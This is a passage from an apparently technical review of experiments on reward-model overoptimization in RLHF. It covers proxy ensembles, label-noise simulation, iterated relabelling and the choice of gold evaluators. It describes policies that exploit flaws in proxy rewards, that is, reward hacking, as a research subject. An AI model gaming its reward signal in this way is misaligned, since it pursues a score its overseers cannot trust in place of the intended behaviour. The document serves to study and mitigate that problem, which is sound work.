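| | Rewards from the five proxies | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus weighted variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Response B | 0.6, 0.8, 0.5, 0.7, 3.9 | 1.30 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Four of the five proxies give A the higher reward, but the fifth has a flaw that leads it to give B a reward of 3.9. Training only the fifth proxy would therefore lead to B being selected. The mean also selects B, because the 3.9 outweighs the other four rewards. Both cautious formulas select A. The variance penalty subtracts 0.85 points from B, whose rewards have a variance of 1.7, and only 0.01 from A.

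The variance penalty's choice depends on $\lambda$. In this example it selects A only if $\lambda$ is above 0.18, so a weight of 0.1 would select B. The choice also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. With doubled rewards, the threshold falls to 0.09, so a weight of 0.1 would select A. A good value of $\lambda$ for one set of proxies may therefore be too low or too high for another. The worst case has no weight to tune, but it discards a good response whenever one proxy scores it too low.

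None of the formulas helps if all five proxies overrate the same response, and proxies that share a pretrained model and training data will make some of the same mistakes. According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Eisenstein and colleagues observed in 2024 that policies still exploit these shared mistakes.

### Results for best-of-n

With the 44-million-parameter proxies, best-of-n did not overoptimize either cautious reward, with or without label errors. It still overoptimized the mean reward when 25% of the labels were wrong.

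Coste and colleagues compared the ensembles' final gold scores with the average for the five proxies used one at a time. With correct labels, the ensembles improved the score by about 30%. With 25% wrong labels, the improvement was up to 70% according to the abstract and about 75% according to the body of the paper. Percentage improvements in a reward are hard to interpret because they depend on an arbitrary zero point. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 is a 75% improvement, but adding one point to every score would make it a 21% improvement.

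Win rates avoid this problem. For each prompt, Coste and colleagues checked whether the ensemble's or the single proxy's response had the higher gold score. An ensemble no better than a single proxy would win 50% of the time.

| Method, proxy size and labels | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus weighted variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 44M, correct labels | 54.9% | 57.1% | 57.2% |
| Best-of-n, 44M, 25% wrong | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
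| Best-of-n, 7M, 25% wrong | 57.7% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n, 1.3B, 25% wrong | 72.3% | 71.2% | 73.8% |
| PPO, 44M, correct labels | 58.1% | 59.4% | 60.2% |
| PPO, 44M, 25% wrong | 60.2% | 62.2% | 63.0% |
| PPO, 7M, 25% wrong | 50.8% | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| PPO, 1.3B, 25% wrong | 56.2% | 62.9% | 63.1% |

The improvement of 70% or 75% corresponds to the second row, where the ensembles win about 58% of comparisons, a real gain but a smaller one than 70% or 75% suggests. In the same row, the plain mean does about as well as the cautious formulas, so most of the benefit there comes from averaging out the proxies' individual errors. The cautious formulas help more under PPO, especially with the smallest proxies, where the mean is barely better than a single proxy.

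The five proxies also varied when the researchers used them one at a time. With correct labels, some led best-of-n to overoptimize, but the one with the highest validation loss did not. A developer who trains a single reward model may therefore get a bad one, and the usual test on held-out labels may not reveal it. The 2022 evidence that validation loss predicts how well a proxy withstands optimization was also weak. An ensemble largely removes this risk but requires training and running several reward models. The results improved noticeably between three proxies and four, but a fifth usually added little.

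### Results for PPO

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO, where the cautious rewards eliminated it only when combined with the small KL penalty of 0.01 described earlier. Even without a penalty, they gave higher final gold scores than a single proxy. At every penalty Coste and colleagues tried, the cautious ensembles matched or beat the average single proxy, and the difference was largest when the penalty was small.

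The researchers extended one set of runs, with the small KL penalty and 25% wrong labels, from 3,000 steps to 10,000, and the ensembles' gold scores remained stable. They conclude that ensembles remove the need to stop training early, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one proxy size and one gold model. For their main PPO comparison, they also chose each method's KL penalty by final gold score, which a developer without a gold model could not do.

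The researchers also tracked how much the five proxies disagreed about the policy's responses during PPO on the partly wrong labels. When the policy maximized the mean, the variance grew to about 2.5 times its starting value, so the policy was moving towards responses that only some of the proxies rated highly. The variance penalty discouraged this shift, and the variance grew by only about 20%.

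The paper also includes some of the final responses. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained with PPO against a single proxy named Seattle-Tacoma International Airport and then repeated, with small variations, that it is a major hub for many airlines. The policy trained with the ensemble's variance penalty avoided this repetition but put the airport about 70 miles east of the city. The airport is actually about 14 miles south of downtown, so the repetitive answer's figure of 10 miles was much closer. Coste and colleagues measured all their gains with the gold model and did not ask people to compare the policies.

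### Open testbeds up to 2026

Several later studies used the same components. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* kept the Pythia policy and the AlpacaFarm gold model. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) also adopted the Cambridge team's settings for training reward models. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) started their proxies from a fine-tuned model that the Cambridge team had released. They repeated the cycle of labelling, reward-model training and PPO four times, and each time the gold model labelled responses from the latest policy.

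Other studies used different gold models. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) used a public reward model from OpenAssistant, an open chatbot project. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) trained a new gold model from Llama 3 8B, partly on GPT-4 labels, and used the much smaller TinyLlama as the proxy.

The table gives the main components of seven open testbeds. "AlpacaFarm 7B" is the Stanford reward model.

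| Study | Policy | Proxy | Gold | Prompts | Open materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 7B | 13 simulated annotators | AlpacaFarm | Released code, data and reward model |
| Coste and colleagues | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 7M, 44M, 1.3B | AlpacaFarm 7B | AlpacaFarm | Released code and a fine-tuned model |
| *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 70M | AlpacaFarm 7B | AlpacaFarm | Uses the Stanford gold model |
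| *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* | Pythia 160M, 1.4B, 2.8B | Pythia 14M, 70M, 160M | OpenAssistant reward model | AlpacaFarm, Anthropic dialogues | Uses a public gold model |
| *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia, several sizes | AlpacaFarm 7B | AlpacaFarm | Uses the Cambridge settings |
| Wolf and colleagues | Pythia 410M | Pythia 70M, 160M | AlpacaFarm 7B | AlpacaFarm | Uses a Cambridge model |
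| *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Pythia 1B, 2.8B; Qwen2.5 1.5B, 3B | Same sizes as the policies | Skywork 8B or GPT-4.1 Nano | AlpacaFarm, Reddit posts | Uses a public gold model for the smaller policies |

Two of these studies suggest that the ensemble result depends on the setting. In the Llama 3 experiment, PPO still overoptimized when trained on the lowest score from an ensemble. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* retested the variance penalty with three proxies and a relative of PPO that judges each response against the average reward for several responses to the same prompt. On AlpacaFarm prompts, for which the penalty's inventors had developed it, the ensemble raised the win rate against reference answers from 27% to 38% for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy and from 42% to 47% for the 3-billion-parameter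 one. On Reddit summarization, it lowered the win rate for all four policies, with the largest drop from 64% to 38%. This comparison is harder on ensembles than the Cambridge one because the researchers used smaller proxies to keep the ensemble's total size comparable to that of a single reward model. Some of the figures come from a single run.

The experiments are also limited by model size, since no policy in the table has more than 7 billion parameters and most have fewer than 3 billion. The prompts are mostly short, single instructions. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about long conversations or about policies capable enough to find subtler flaws in a reward model. Wolf and colleagues justify their small policy partly by citing the 2022 finding that policy size did not change the shape of the curve. That finding comes from two closed models, and the open studies have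 relied on it more than they have tested it.

Sharing components makes the studies' results easier to compare but means they are not independent. Four of the seven testbeds use the same gold model, so a quirk in its preferences could produce the same misleading result in all four. The Cambridge study, the energy-based study and Wolf and colleagues all train their reward models for five passes at the same learning rate. Five passes over partly wrong labels may lead individual proxies to memorize errors. Averaging several proxies would then look more useful than it would be with better-trained ones, and replications that keep the same setting cannot reveal this.

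## Turning gold scores into preference labels

A gold model gives each response a number, but a proxy trains on comparisons, so experimenters need a rule for turning two gold scores into a preference label. Gao and colleagues used deterministic labels, which always mark the response with the higher gold score as preferred. Coste and colleagues started from the same labels and, in one version of their dataset, flipped a random 25% of them to imitate human disagreement. Aouad and colleagues ran some of their experiments with labels sampled according to the Bradley–Terry probability, so the response with the higher gold score is usually, but not always, preferred.

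The gold scores might differ by 0.5 in one pair of responses and by 3 in another.

| Labelling rule | Better response preferred, lead of 0.5 | Better response preferred, lead of 3 | Proxy's best-fitting leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 100% | 100% | No finite value |
| 25% flipped | 75% | 75% | 1.1 and 1.1 |
| Sampled | 62% | 95% | 0.5 and 3 |

### What a proxy can learn about the size of a difference

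The last column follows from the Bradley–Terry loss. If a share $p$ of the labels on some kind of pair goes to the better response, the loss is lowest when the proxy's lead $\Delta$ satisfies $\sigma(\Delta) = p$, which gives

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With enough sampled labels, a proxy can therefore recover the gold differences. With flipped labels, it learns a lead of $\log 3$, or about 1.1, for both pairs, which doubles the small lead and cuts the large one by almost two-thirds. With deterministic labels, the proxy can always lower its loss by widening the lead, so no finite lead is best.

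A real proxy stops well short of infinite confidence because it cannot always predict which response the gold model scores higher. It makes most of its mistakes on pairs with close gold scores and learns to be less confident about them, so deterministic labels indirectly carry some information about the size of the score gap. But the proxy's confidence reflects how well it can predict the gold model, when it should reflect the size of that gap. A proxy that predicted the gold model perfectly would be nearly certain about the first pair, where the gold model's own probability is 62%. Gao and colleagues corrected this miscalibration by rescaling each proxy's scores after the experiment.

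How much this matters depends on the optimization method. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model used to choose among responses only needs to rank them correctly. Best-of-n would pick the same response even if the proxy badly distorted the differences between scores, as long as the order was right. PPO maximizes the average reward, so the sizes of those differences also matter. If a proxy scores both leads at 1.1, the policy gets as much extra reward for a trivial improvement as for a large one.

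A gold model could also supply the probabilities themselves, 62% and 95%, as soft labels. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes building such labels from several raters' votes or from an AI system's scores. In a gold-model experiment, soft labels take no extra work to produce and contain no sampling noise. But human labelling projects usually collect one choice per pair, so a proxy trained on soft labels would have information that an ordinary reward model lacks.

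Gao and colleagues tried sampled labels and mention in a footnote, without figures, that the results were noisier. This is unsurprising, because a single sampled label is right 95% of the time for the pair with a lead of 3, but the pair with a lead of 0.5 would need the majority of about 40 independent labels to be as reliable. A proxy can pool information from similar pairs, so it doesn't need 40 labels on one pair, but it still needs more data than it would with deterministic labels.

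### The scale of the gold scores sets the noise

With sampled labels, the error rate depends on the units of the gold scores. Doubling every score turns leads of 0.5 and 3 into leads of 1 and 6, and the better responses then win 73% and 99.8% of the time. Experimenters can control this with a temperature $\gamma$, preferring the first response with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{gold}}(x,y_1) - r_{\text{gold}}(x,y_2)}{\gamma}\right)$$

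A higher temperature brings every probability closer to 50%. Sun and colleagues work out the share of correct labels when the gold scores of responses to one prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. Only the ratio $s/\gamma$ matters:

| $s/\gamma$ | Labels that prefer the better response |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 67.5% |
| 1.4 | 72.5% |
| 2.0 | 77.8% |
| 3.2 | 84.3% |

An experimenter who rescales the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt and then samples at a temperature of 1 therefore sets the error rate to 32.5%, perhaps without meaning to. Aouad and colleagues sampled from raw gold scores, and 33.6% of their 300,000 labels differed from the deterministic ones, which is close to what the formula gives for a ratio slightly below 1.

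The same temperature can also produce different error rates on different tasks. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained one 11-billion-parameter gold model for Reddit summaries and another for helpful dialogue. To make 25% of the labels wrong, they needed a temperature of 1.25 for the summaries and 0.75 for the dialogues. Interpolating between their settings gives error rates of about 21% for the summaries and 29% for the dialogues at a temperature of 1. A paper that reports only that it used Bradley–Terry labels therefore omits an essential number, the share of labels that sampling changed.

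Aouad and colleagues drew each label once, kept it fixed and trained for a single pass. Making several passes and drawing a new label each time would have been like having several raters label each pair.

Gao, Alon and Metzler also tested whether the kind of error matters when the error rate is the same. They compared random flips, sampled labels, and labels from gold scores with normally distributed noise added to each score. They trained a 770-million-parameter policy on the labels with DPO and used the gold model to compare its responses with those of the initial policy. At equal error rates, the three kinds of noise did similar harm. Below an error rate of 30%, ten more percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than ten points, but above 40% the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% of the labels wrong, the trained policy won more than half of the comparisons.

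This suggests that the choice between flipping and sampling labels matters less than the error rate. However, DPO has no separate proxy reward model, and a final win rate does not show when a policy starts to overoptimize or how wide the proxy–gold gap becomes. Two labelling rules could produce equally good policies at one setting but different overoptimization curves.

### Simulated errors and human disagreement

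Coste and colleagues justified their 25% by noting that human annotators typically agree with one another 60–75% of the time. But the rate at which two raters disagree is not the rate at which one rater is wrong. If each rater independently reverses the correct label with probability $e$, two raters agree with probability

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2$$

because they agree when both are right and when both are wrong. With $e$ at 25%, they agree only 62.5% of the time. The InstructGPT contractors' agreement of about 73% would correspond to an error rate of 16%. The crowdworkers in AlpacaFarm were less consistent. One of them agreed with the majority of three others 66% of the time, which under the same assumptions implies an error rate of about 26%. So 25% is a sensible choice for the AlpacaFarm prompts that Coste and colleagues used, but too high for a better-trained group of labellers. In an additional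 test they flipped 35% of the labels, which would leave two raters agreeing just 54.5% of the time, and ensembles still helped.

Random flips do not produce realistic errors even when they match the overall rate, because they are as common on obvious pairs as on close ones. The worse response would be labeled as preferred a quarter of the time, even when it was gibberish. Deterministic labels contain no disagreement. Sampled labels are more realistic because people find it harder to choose between responses of similar quality, as Sun and colleagues note, drawing on work in psychology.

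The sampled rule also rests on an unrealistic assumption. Sun and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model holds if each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's value, and the difference between the two biases in each pair is drawn independently from a logistic distribution. But someone who likes short answers will favour them in pair after pair, so that person's biases are not independent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, treats the Bradley–Terry model as a rough approximation for this reason. Real labels, according to the monograph, also reflect ambiguity, fatigue, the task instructions, raters' expertise and disagreement about values.

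Label errors in the simulation are independent, which makes them easier to remove than errors in human labels. Whether labels are flipped or sampled, the majority label on a pair will match the gold model's preference given enough labels, so collecting more data eventually removes the errors. More data would not remove a bias that most human raters share, such as a preference for lists.

AlpacaFarm tried to go further by using 13 simulated annotators, each with its own prompt, so that each could make its own consistent mistakes. Dubois and colleagues measured variability as the rate at which one annotation disagreed with the majority of three others. The rate was 0.35 for people, 0.26 for the simulated pool and 0.10 for a single GPT-4 prompt. Adding random errors to the training labels raised the pool's rate to 0.43, so the labels that best reproduced overoptimization varied more than human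 ones. Overoptimization was strongest with both the varied pool and the random errors, though it also seemed to occur with random errors alone.

### Ties, close pairs and presentation order

In rare cases, two different responses receive exactly the same gold score, partly because computers store scores with limited precision. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, values between 4 and 8 are spaced 1/32 apart. Aouad and colleagues broke exact ties at random. They also excluded pairs of identical responses, which would have been useless for training. A reward model gives identical texts the same score, so its loss on such a pair is always 0.693, whatever the label.

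Near-ties are a larger problem for deterministic labels, because a lead of 0.01 counts as a full win. An experimenter can instead record a tie or drop the pair. The simulated teacher in B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark for learning robot behaviour from preferences, marks similar attempts as equal and skips pairs in which both are poor. It can also choose at random, with odds that depend on the size of the difference, make occasional mistakes, and judge mainly by the end of an attempt. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) applies all five changes to every query and describes the resulting reward models as substantially different from those trained on perfect labels. Gao, Alon and Metzler left out ties and skipped pairs, reasoning that people who compare texts usually have to pick one.

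They did, however, test discarding close pairs. They kept a pair only if the gold model's probability for the better response exceeded a threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, a pair needs a lead of at least 1.39, so the pair with a lead of 0.5 would be dropped and the one with a lead of 3 kept. This removed more than half of the data but consistently improved the policy when the errors came from sampling or noisy scores, since those errors concentrate in close pairs. It did not help against random flips, because the remaining pairs had the same share of wrong labels as before. A very strict threshold of 0.99 made the policy worse in every case because it left too little data. A project with human labellers could not copy the procedure exactly, because the procedure used the gold model's scores to identify close pairs.

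Close pairs are also worth keeping because they are better than distant pairs for learning the size of a reward difference. When a proxy's estimate of a preference probability $p$ is slightly off, the error in the implied reward difference is about $1/(p(1-p))$ times as large. An error of one percentage point shifts the difference by 0.04 when $p$ is 62% but by 0.22 when $p$ is 95%. Sun and colleagues conclude that comparisons should be between responses with fairly similar rewards, although distant pairs are better for learning which response is better. Close pairs may also matter more for best-of-n with a large n, where the proxy must choose among several good candidates.

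Sun and colleagues also propose comparing responses to different prompts. When labels are sampled, this reduces errors, because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality than responses to the same prompt. A gold reward model scores each response separately, so any two can be compared, even if people might find the comparison odd.

Scoring responses separately also keeps their order from affecting the label, since swapping them only changes the sign of the difference. When the gold evaluator is a language model that reads both responses in one prompt, order can matter, as it did in AlpacaFarm. Randomizing the order keeps this bias from systematically favouring one source of responses, but it does not remove the errors. Suppose a judge in effect adds 1 point to the first response and picks the higher total. It will always judge the pair with a lead of 3 correctly, but it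 will always pick the first response in the pair with a lead of 0.5. With random order, half of the labels on pairs like the second will be wrong. The experimenter can have each pair judged in both orders and discard it if the judgments disagree, but this doubles the number of judgments and removes close pairs.

### Which policy writes the pairs

In the 2022 experiment and the Cambridge replication, the initial policy generated both responses in each pair. Aouad and colleagues also used a single fixed policy, Qwen3-4B, to generate 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They divided each prompt's responses into 300 pairs.

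The policy that generates the responses affects the proxy even if the gold model and the labelling rule stay the same. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, from best to worst, and 25% of the labels are flipped. A proxy fitted to any one pair alone would score the better response 1.1 higher. But the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, so all three gaps cannot be 1.1. If the three pairs are equally common, the best fit is a gap of 0.76 for each neighbouring pair and 1.51 between A and C. If the policy never produces A and C as a pair, the proxy can fit the other two pairs exactly, and the gap between A and C becomes 2.2.

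*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that whenever no Bradley–Terry model can reproduce the preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on which policy wrote the responses. Sampled labels avoid this in principle because they follow a Bradley–Terry model by construction, but a small proxy trained on limited data will still fit best where it has the most examples.

The error rate also depends on the policy. If the policy writes very similar responses to a prompt, their gold scores will be close together, and sampled labels will be wrong more often. Deterministic labels would not become less accurate. Optimization can make a policy's responses more uniform, so the choice between sampled and deterministic labels matters when an experimenter collects new labels on an optimized policy.

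### Relabelling in rounds

A policy under optimization eventually writes responses unlike any in the labelled pairs. One remedy is to pause, have the current policy write new pairs, label them, train a new proxy and resume. Anthropic's 2022 assistant project did this with human labels. A gold model can provide the new labels within minutes.

Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to predict how much this would help, but did not run the experiment. For a single round of reinforcement learning that covers a distance $d$, the curve gives a gold score of $R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$.

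Now split the same distance into $k$ equal rounds, each covering $d/k$. Assume that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same in every round and that distances add up across rounds. Each round then contributes $R(d/k)$, and the total is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d\log k$$

Relabelling therefore adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$ mostly to the proxy's failures on unfamiliar responses, which fresh labels should reduce. The $\alpha$ term does not change, so under the formula, relabelling does not reduce losses from random noise in the proxy's scores.

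With the invented reinforcement learning coefficients from earlier, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, a single round peaks at a gold score of 1.79 when $d$ is 4.5. Covering that distance in four rounds would raise the score by 2.49, to 4.28. The policy could also go further, because the peak would be four times as far away and four times as high, at 7.17.

These gains are suspiciously large, because for any fixed distance the formula predicts that the score grows without limit as the number of rounds increases. The unlimited growth comes from the curve's infinite slope at $d = 0$, which was already known to be wrong. Many short rounds would rely on that part of the curve, so Gao and colleagues expect the prediction to fail beyond some number of rounds. The assumption that distances add up has better support, because they found that without a penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the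 number of steps, so $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the steps. Gao and colleagues did not test the assumption that the coefficients stay constant.

### Four rounds with a gold model

Wolf and colleagues ran the experiment in 2025 with the AlpacaFarm gold model. In each of four rounds, they used new pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions and trained the policy with PPO for 6,000 steps. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds. After the first round, every run needs its own labels because each policy generates different responses. Eight runs of one configuration use up to 32,000 labels, which would cost $9,600 at the rate AlpacaFarm paid its crowdworkers. The gold model can produce that many labels in about an hour at the earlier estimate of 17 scores a second.

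They compared three ways of combining the labels from successive rounds:

- training the new proxy only on the latest 1,000 pairs;
- training it on all the pairs collected so far, which gives 4,000 by the last round;
- training it on a sample from every round, with the total kept at 1,000.

For this comparison, each round restarted PPO from the initial policy. Using all the pairs worked best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats of KL. Sampling was slightly better than using only the latest pairs. All three methods greatly improved on the first round, in which the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and became negative. After four rounds, the gold score stayed positive even at high KL.

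Using all the pairs gives the proxy both more data and newer data, so its advantage combines two effects. The first round also leaves a lot of room for improvement because it has only 1,000 comparisons. In the 2022 experiment, proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing, though that threshold may not apply to different models. But the two methods that kept the total at 1,000 also prevented the collapse, so the newer responses must have helped even without additional data.

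Reusing old proxies worked less well than reusing old data. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the rewards of all the proxies so far, taking the lowest reward, and averaging the proxies' parameters into a single model. With 70-million-parameter proxies, none of these clearly beat using the newest proxy alone. With 160-million-parameter proxies, averaging the rewards or taking the lowest did nearly as well as training on all the pairs.

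The policy used to start each round also mattered. Gao and colleagues' formula describes a policy that continues from the end of the last round. When Wolf and colleagues did this, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. They attribute this to the policy's loss of variety during prolonged optimization. Starting from a blend of the previous round's initial and final parameters gave steady improvement, but runs that had overoptimized badly did not recover. Restarting from the initial policy was most reliable, although it discards whatever the earlier policies had learned.

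The experiment therefore supports the idea that relabelling helps, but not the predicted amount. Wolf and colleagues did not estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each round or fit the extra term. In the configuration that worked best, every round starts again from the same place, so distances do not accumulate. The coefficients probably changed too, since the proxy–gold gap narrowed from round to round. The configuration closest to the formula failed, but its rounds were longer than Gao and colleagues had imagined. They had pictured dividing a fixed distance into shorter rounds, whereas Wolf and colleagues gave every round the full 6,000 steps, enough to carry the first well past its peak. A fair test would stop each round early and continue from there.

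Gains shrank with each round and, for most methods, levelled off after three. Some overoptimization remained after four rounds in every configuration. It was small when measured by average scores, but averages can leave out differences among the highest-scoring responses, which influence the policy most. Wolf and colleagues therefore also put the proxy and gold scores on the same scale and compared their whole distributions. In every round, the two distributions diverged again at high KL.

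More rounds may not remove the rest. Wolf and colleagues relate the process to a theory of models whose predictions change the data they later receive. In that theory, repeated retraining converges to a stable model at a steady rate if, among other conditions, a small change in the model causes only a small change in the new data. PPO can break this condition because a slightly different proxy may lead to a very different policy, which then generates very different pairs for the gold model to label.

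## Choosing the gold evaluator

The same gold evaluator usually supplies the labels that train the proxy and the scores that judge the policy, so its weaknesses affect both ends of the experiment. A good one meets four requirements:

- It judges responses better than the proxy does. Otherwise, a disagreement between the two might be the gold evaluator's mistake.
- Its preferences are too complex for the proxy to copy exactly, because a perfect copy would leave no proxy–gold gap to measure.
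- It stays reliable on the unusual responses of a heavily optimized policy, where the gold score is supposed to reveal the damage.
- It is cheap enough to score responses by the hundred thousand.

### How the requirements conflict

More accurate evaluators tend to be more expensive to run. Raychev and colleagues trained some judges to reason in writing before giving a verdict and others to give only a verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold labels more often at every model size, although the two kinds also differed in how they were trained. Their 32-billion-parameter gold evaluator still gives only a short verdict, because written reasoning would have made the evaluation too expensive.

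Larger models also cost more to run. Aouad and colleagues needed gold scores for 600,000 responses to make their training labels. Under the earlier assumptions about the cost of gold scoring, a 6-billion-parameter model would score them in 10 hours for $20, while their 70-billion-parameter model would take 117 hours and cost about $230. Their best-of-n curves also use 8,192 responses per evaluation prompt, and scoring these adds about an hour and a half per prompt.

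A gold evaluator with very complex preferences is hard to copy, but proxies also have trouble learning from it. If every proxy were as weak as the smallest ones that Gao and colleagues left out, the gold score would stay low simply because the proxies had learned so little.

Making a gold evaluator reliable on unusual responses requires human labels that usually don't exist, because people can't label an optimized policy's responses until that policy has been trained. Without such labels, a reward model can be much less accurate on unfamiliar text. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 76% of comparisons when every token in the responses was reasonably likely given the proxy's training data, but on 58% when the responses contained very unlikely tokens. The gold model in that study is also a learned reward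 model, so it presumably has a similar weakness outside its own training data.

### What a size ratio leaves out

Experimenters often meet these requirements by making the gold model several times larger than the proxy, though size alone doesn't guarantee them. A 70-billion-parameter model that had learned only to prefer longer answers would be a poor judge, and a program that counts words could reproduce its preferences exactly.

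How closely a proxy follows the gold model can depend as much on its pretraining and data as on its size. Raychev and colleagues compared two judges with 4 billion parameters each. The untrained judge agreed with the gold labels 60% of the time, and the trained one 83%. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained proxies from three model families on labels from the same 8-billion-parameter gold models. With 20,000 pairs each, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen proxy predicted 87% of held-out labels, compared with 80% for a 1-billion-parameter Llama proxy. The Qwen proxy needed only 3,000 pairs to match the Llama proxy's accuracy.

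The same study suggests that a proxy about one-fifth the size of the gold model can copy it quite closely. A separate 31-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold scores on 86% of 444 pairs, about the same rate as the Qwen proxy, though the two rates are only loosely comparable because they come from different sets of pairs.

### Gold evaluators from 2022 to 2026

The table compares the size of each gold evaluator with that of the largest proxy used with it. The last column gives the researchers' reason for their choice or, where they had no specific reason, its main advantage.

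| Study | Gold evaluator | Largest proxy | Size ratio | Reason or main advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | InstructGPT's 6B reward model | 3B | 2 | Trained on contractors' choices in the same setting |
| Coste and colleagues | AlpacaFarm 7B | 1.3B | 5 | Public, and trained on human labels |
| *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* | Llama 3 8B, trained on public preference data | 2.7B | 3 | Human evaluation would cost too much |
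| *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, smaller policies | Skywork 8B | 1.5B | 5 | Among the top reward models on a public benchmark |
| The same study, larger policies | GPT-4.1 Nano | 3B | Undisclosed | Larger proxies need a more capable evaluator |
| Wang and colleagues | Average of two Skywork 8B models | 1.7B | 5 | Does not depend on a single model family |
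| Raychev and colleagues | Qwen3 32B, verdict only | 14B | 2 | Trained for the task and affordable to run |
| Aouad and colleagues | Nemotron 70B reward model | 4B | 18 | Much larger than every proxy |

The 32-billion-parameter model is only about twice the size of its largest proxy, the same ratio as in 2022.

The InstructGPT and AlpacaFarm reward models reflect human judgment most directly, because they were trained on people's choices. The advantage of a gold model trained on public data is that other teams can inspect the data and train their own version. The Llama 3 model was trained on 57,000 pairs, nearly six times as many as AlpacaFarm collected from people. However, GPT-4 labeled all 57,000, so the gold model learned GPT-4's preferences rather than people's.

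Choosing a model from a public benchmark avoids the need to train one and provides some evidence of its quality. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tests whether reward models can identify the best of several responses. Leading models did worst at following precise instructions, mathematics and factual accuracy. One of the two models that Wang and colleagues average scored 78.4 overall, but between 50.0 and 96.4 on the benchmark's six parts. A high overall score can therefore hide a weakness that matters for a particular set of prompts. The benchmark's developers also found signs that other teams may have tuned their reward models to the first version of the test, which would make its rankings less informative.

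GPT-4.1 Nano is a general language model that judges responses according to a written prompt. It needs no preference data, and an experimenter can change the standard by rewriting the prompt. However, OpenAI does not disclose its size and can withdraw it.

Changing evaluators partway through a study also makes its results harder to compare. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, policies trained with the paper's method beat human-written Reddit summaries 60% of the time at 1 billion parameters and 72% at 2.8 billion. But Skywork judged the smaller policy and GPT-4.1 Nano judged the larger one. With GPT-4.1 Nano judging both, the smaller policy won 78.5% of the time, so the apparent benefit of size disappeared. The two policies were also trained on labels from different evaluators, which may have contributed to the result.

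Averaging two gold models reduces errors that only one of them makes. Wang and colleagues scaled both sets of scores to a standard deviation of 1 and found a correlation of 0.925 between them. If all the disagreement were independent noise, each model's noise would have a standard deviation of 0.27, and averaging would reduce it to 0.19. Averaging would not reduce errors that both models share. Shared errors are a concern because the two models, despite having different base models, belong to the same series of reward models.

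The two largest gold models have different strengths. Raychev and colleagues trained theirs on 21,000 pairs of stories, the kind of text their policies write. Aouad and colleagues used the gold model with the greatest size advantage over its proxies. This makes it less likely that a proxy will copy the gold model exactly, but it does not show that the gold model's preferences are right.

### Agreement with people

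The most common check is to compare a gold model's choices with human choices on pairs that were not used to train it. Raychev and colleagues reported 79% agreement with Reddit votes on 1,000 pairs of stories, so the margin of error is 2.5 percentage points.

Human labels contain errors, so even a perfect gold model would not agree with all of them. Suppose people label a pair wrongly with probability $e$, the gold model judges it correctly with probability $a$, and their errors are independent. The rate of agreement $g$ is then

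$$g = a(1-e) + (1-a)e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{g-e}{1-2e}$$

The InstructGPT contractors' agreement with one another implied an error rate of about 16%. A perfect gold model would therefore agree with them 84% of the time, and the 72% agreement reported for InstructGPT's reward models would correspond to an accuracy of 82%. This estimate is too high if the reward model has learned the contractors' mistakes, because its errors would then match theirs.

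High agreement does not show that the gold model judges better than the proxy. To show that, experimenters would have to test both models against the same human labels, but they usually test the proxy only against the gold model's labels. Raychev and colleagues' data would allow the comparison, since the 1,000 story pairs used to test the proxies have both vote-based and gold labels.

### Agreement with a second evaluator

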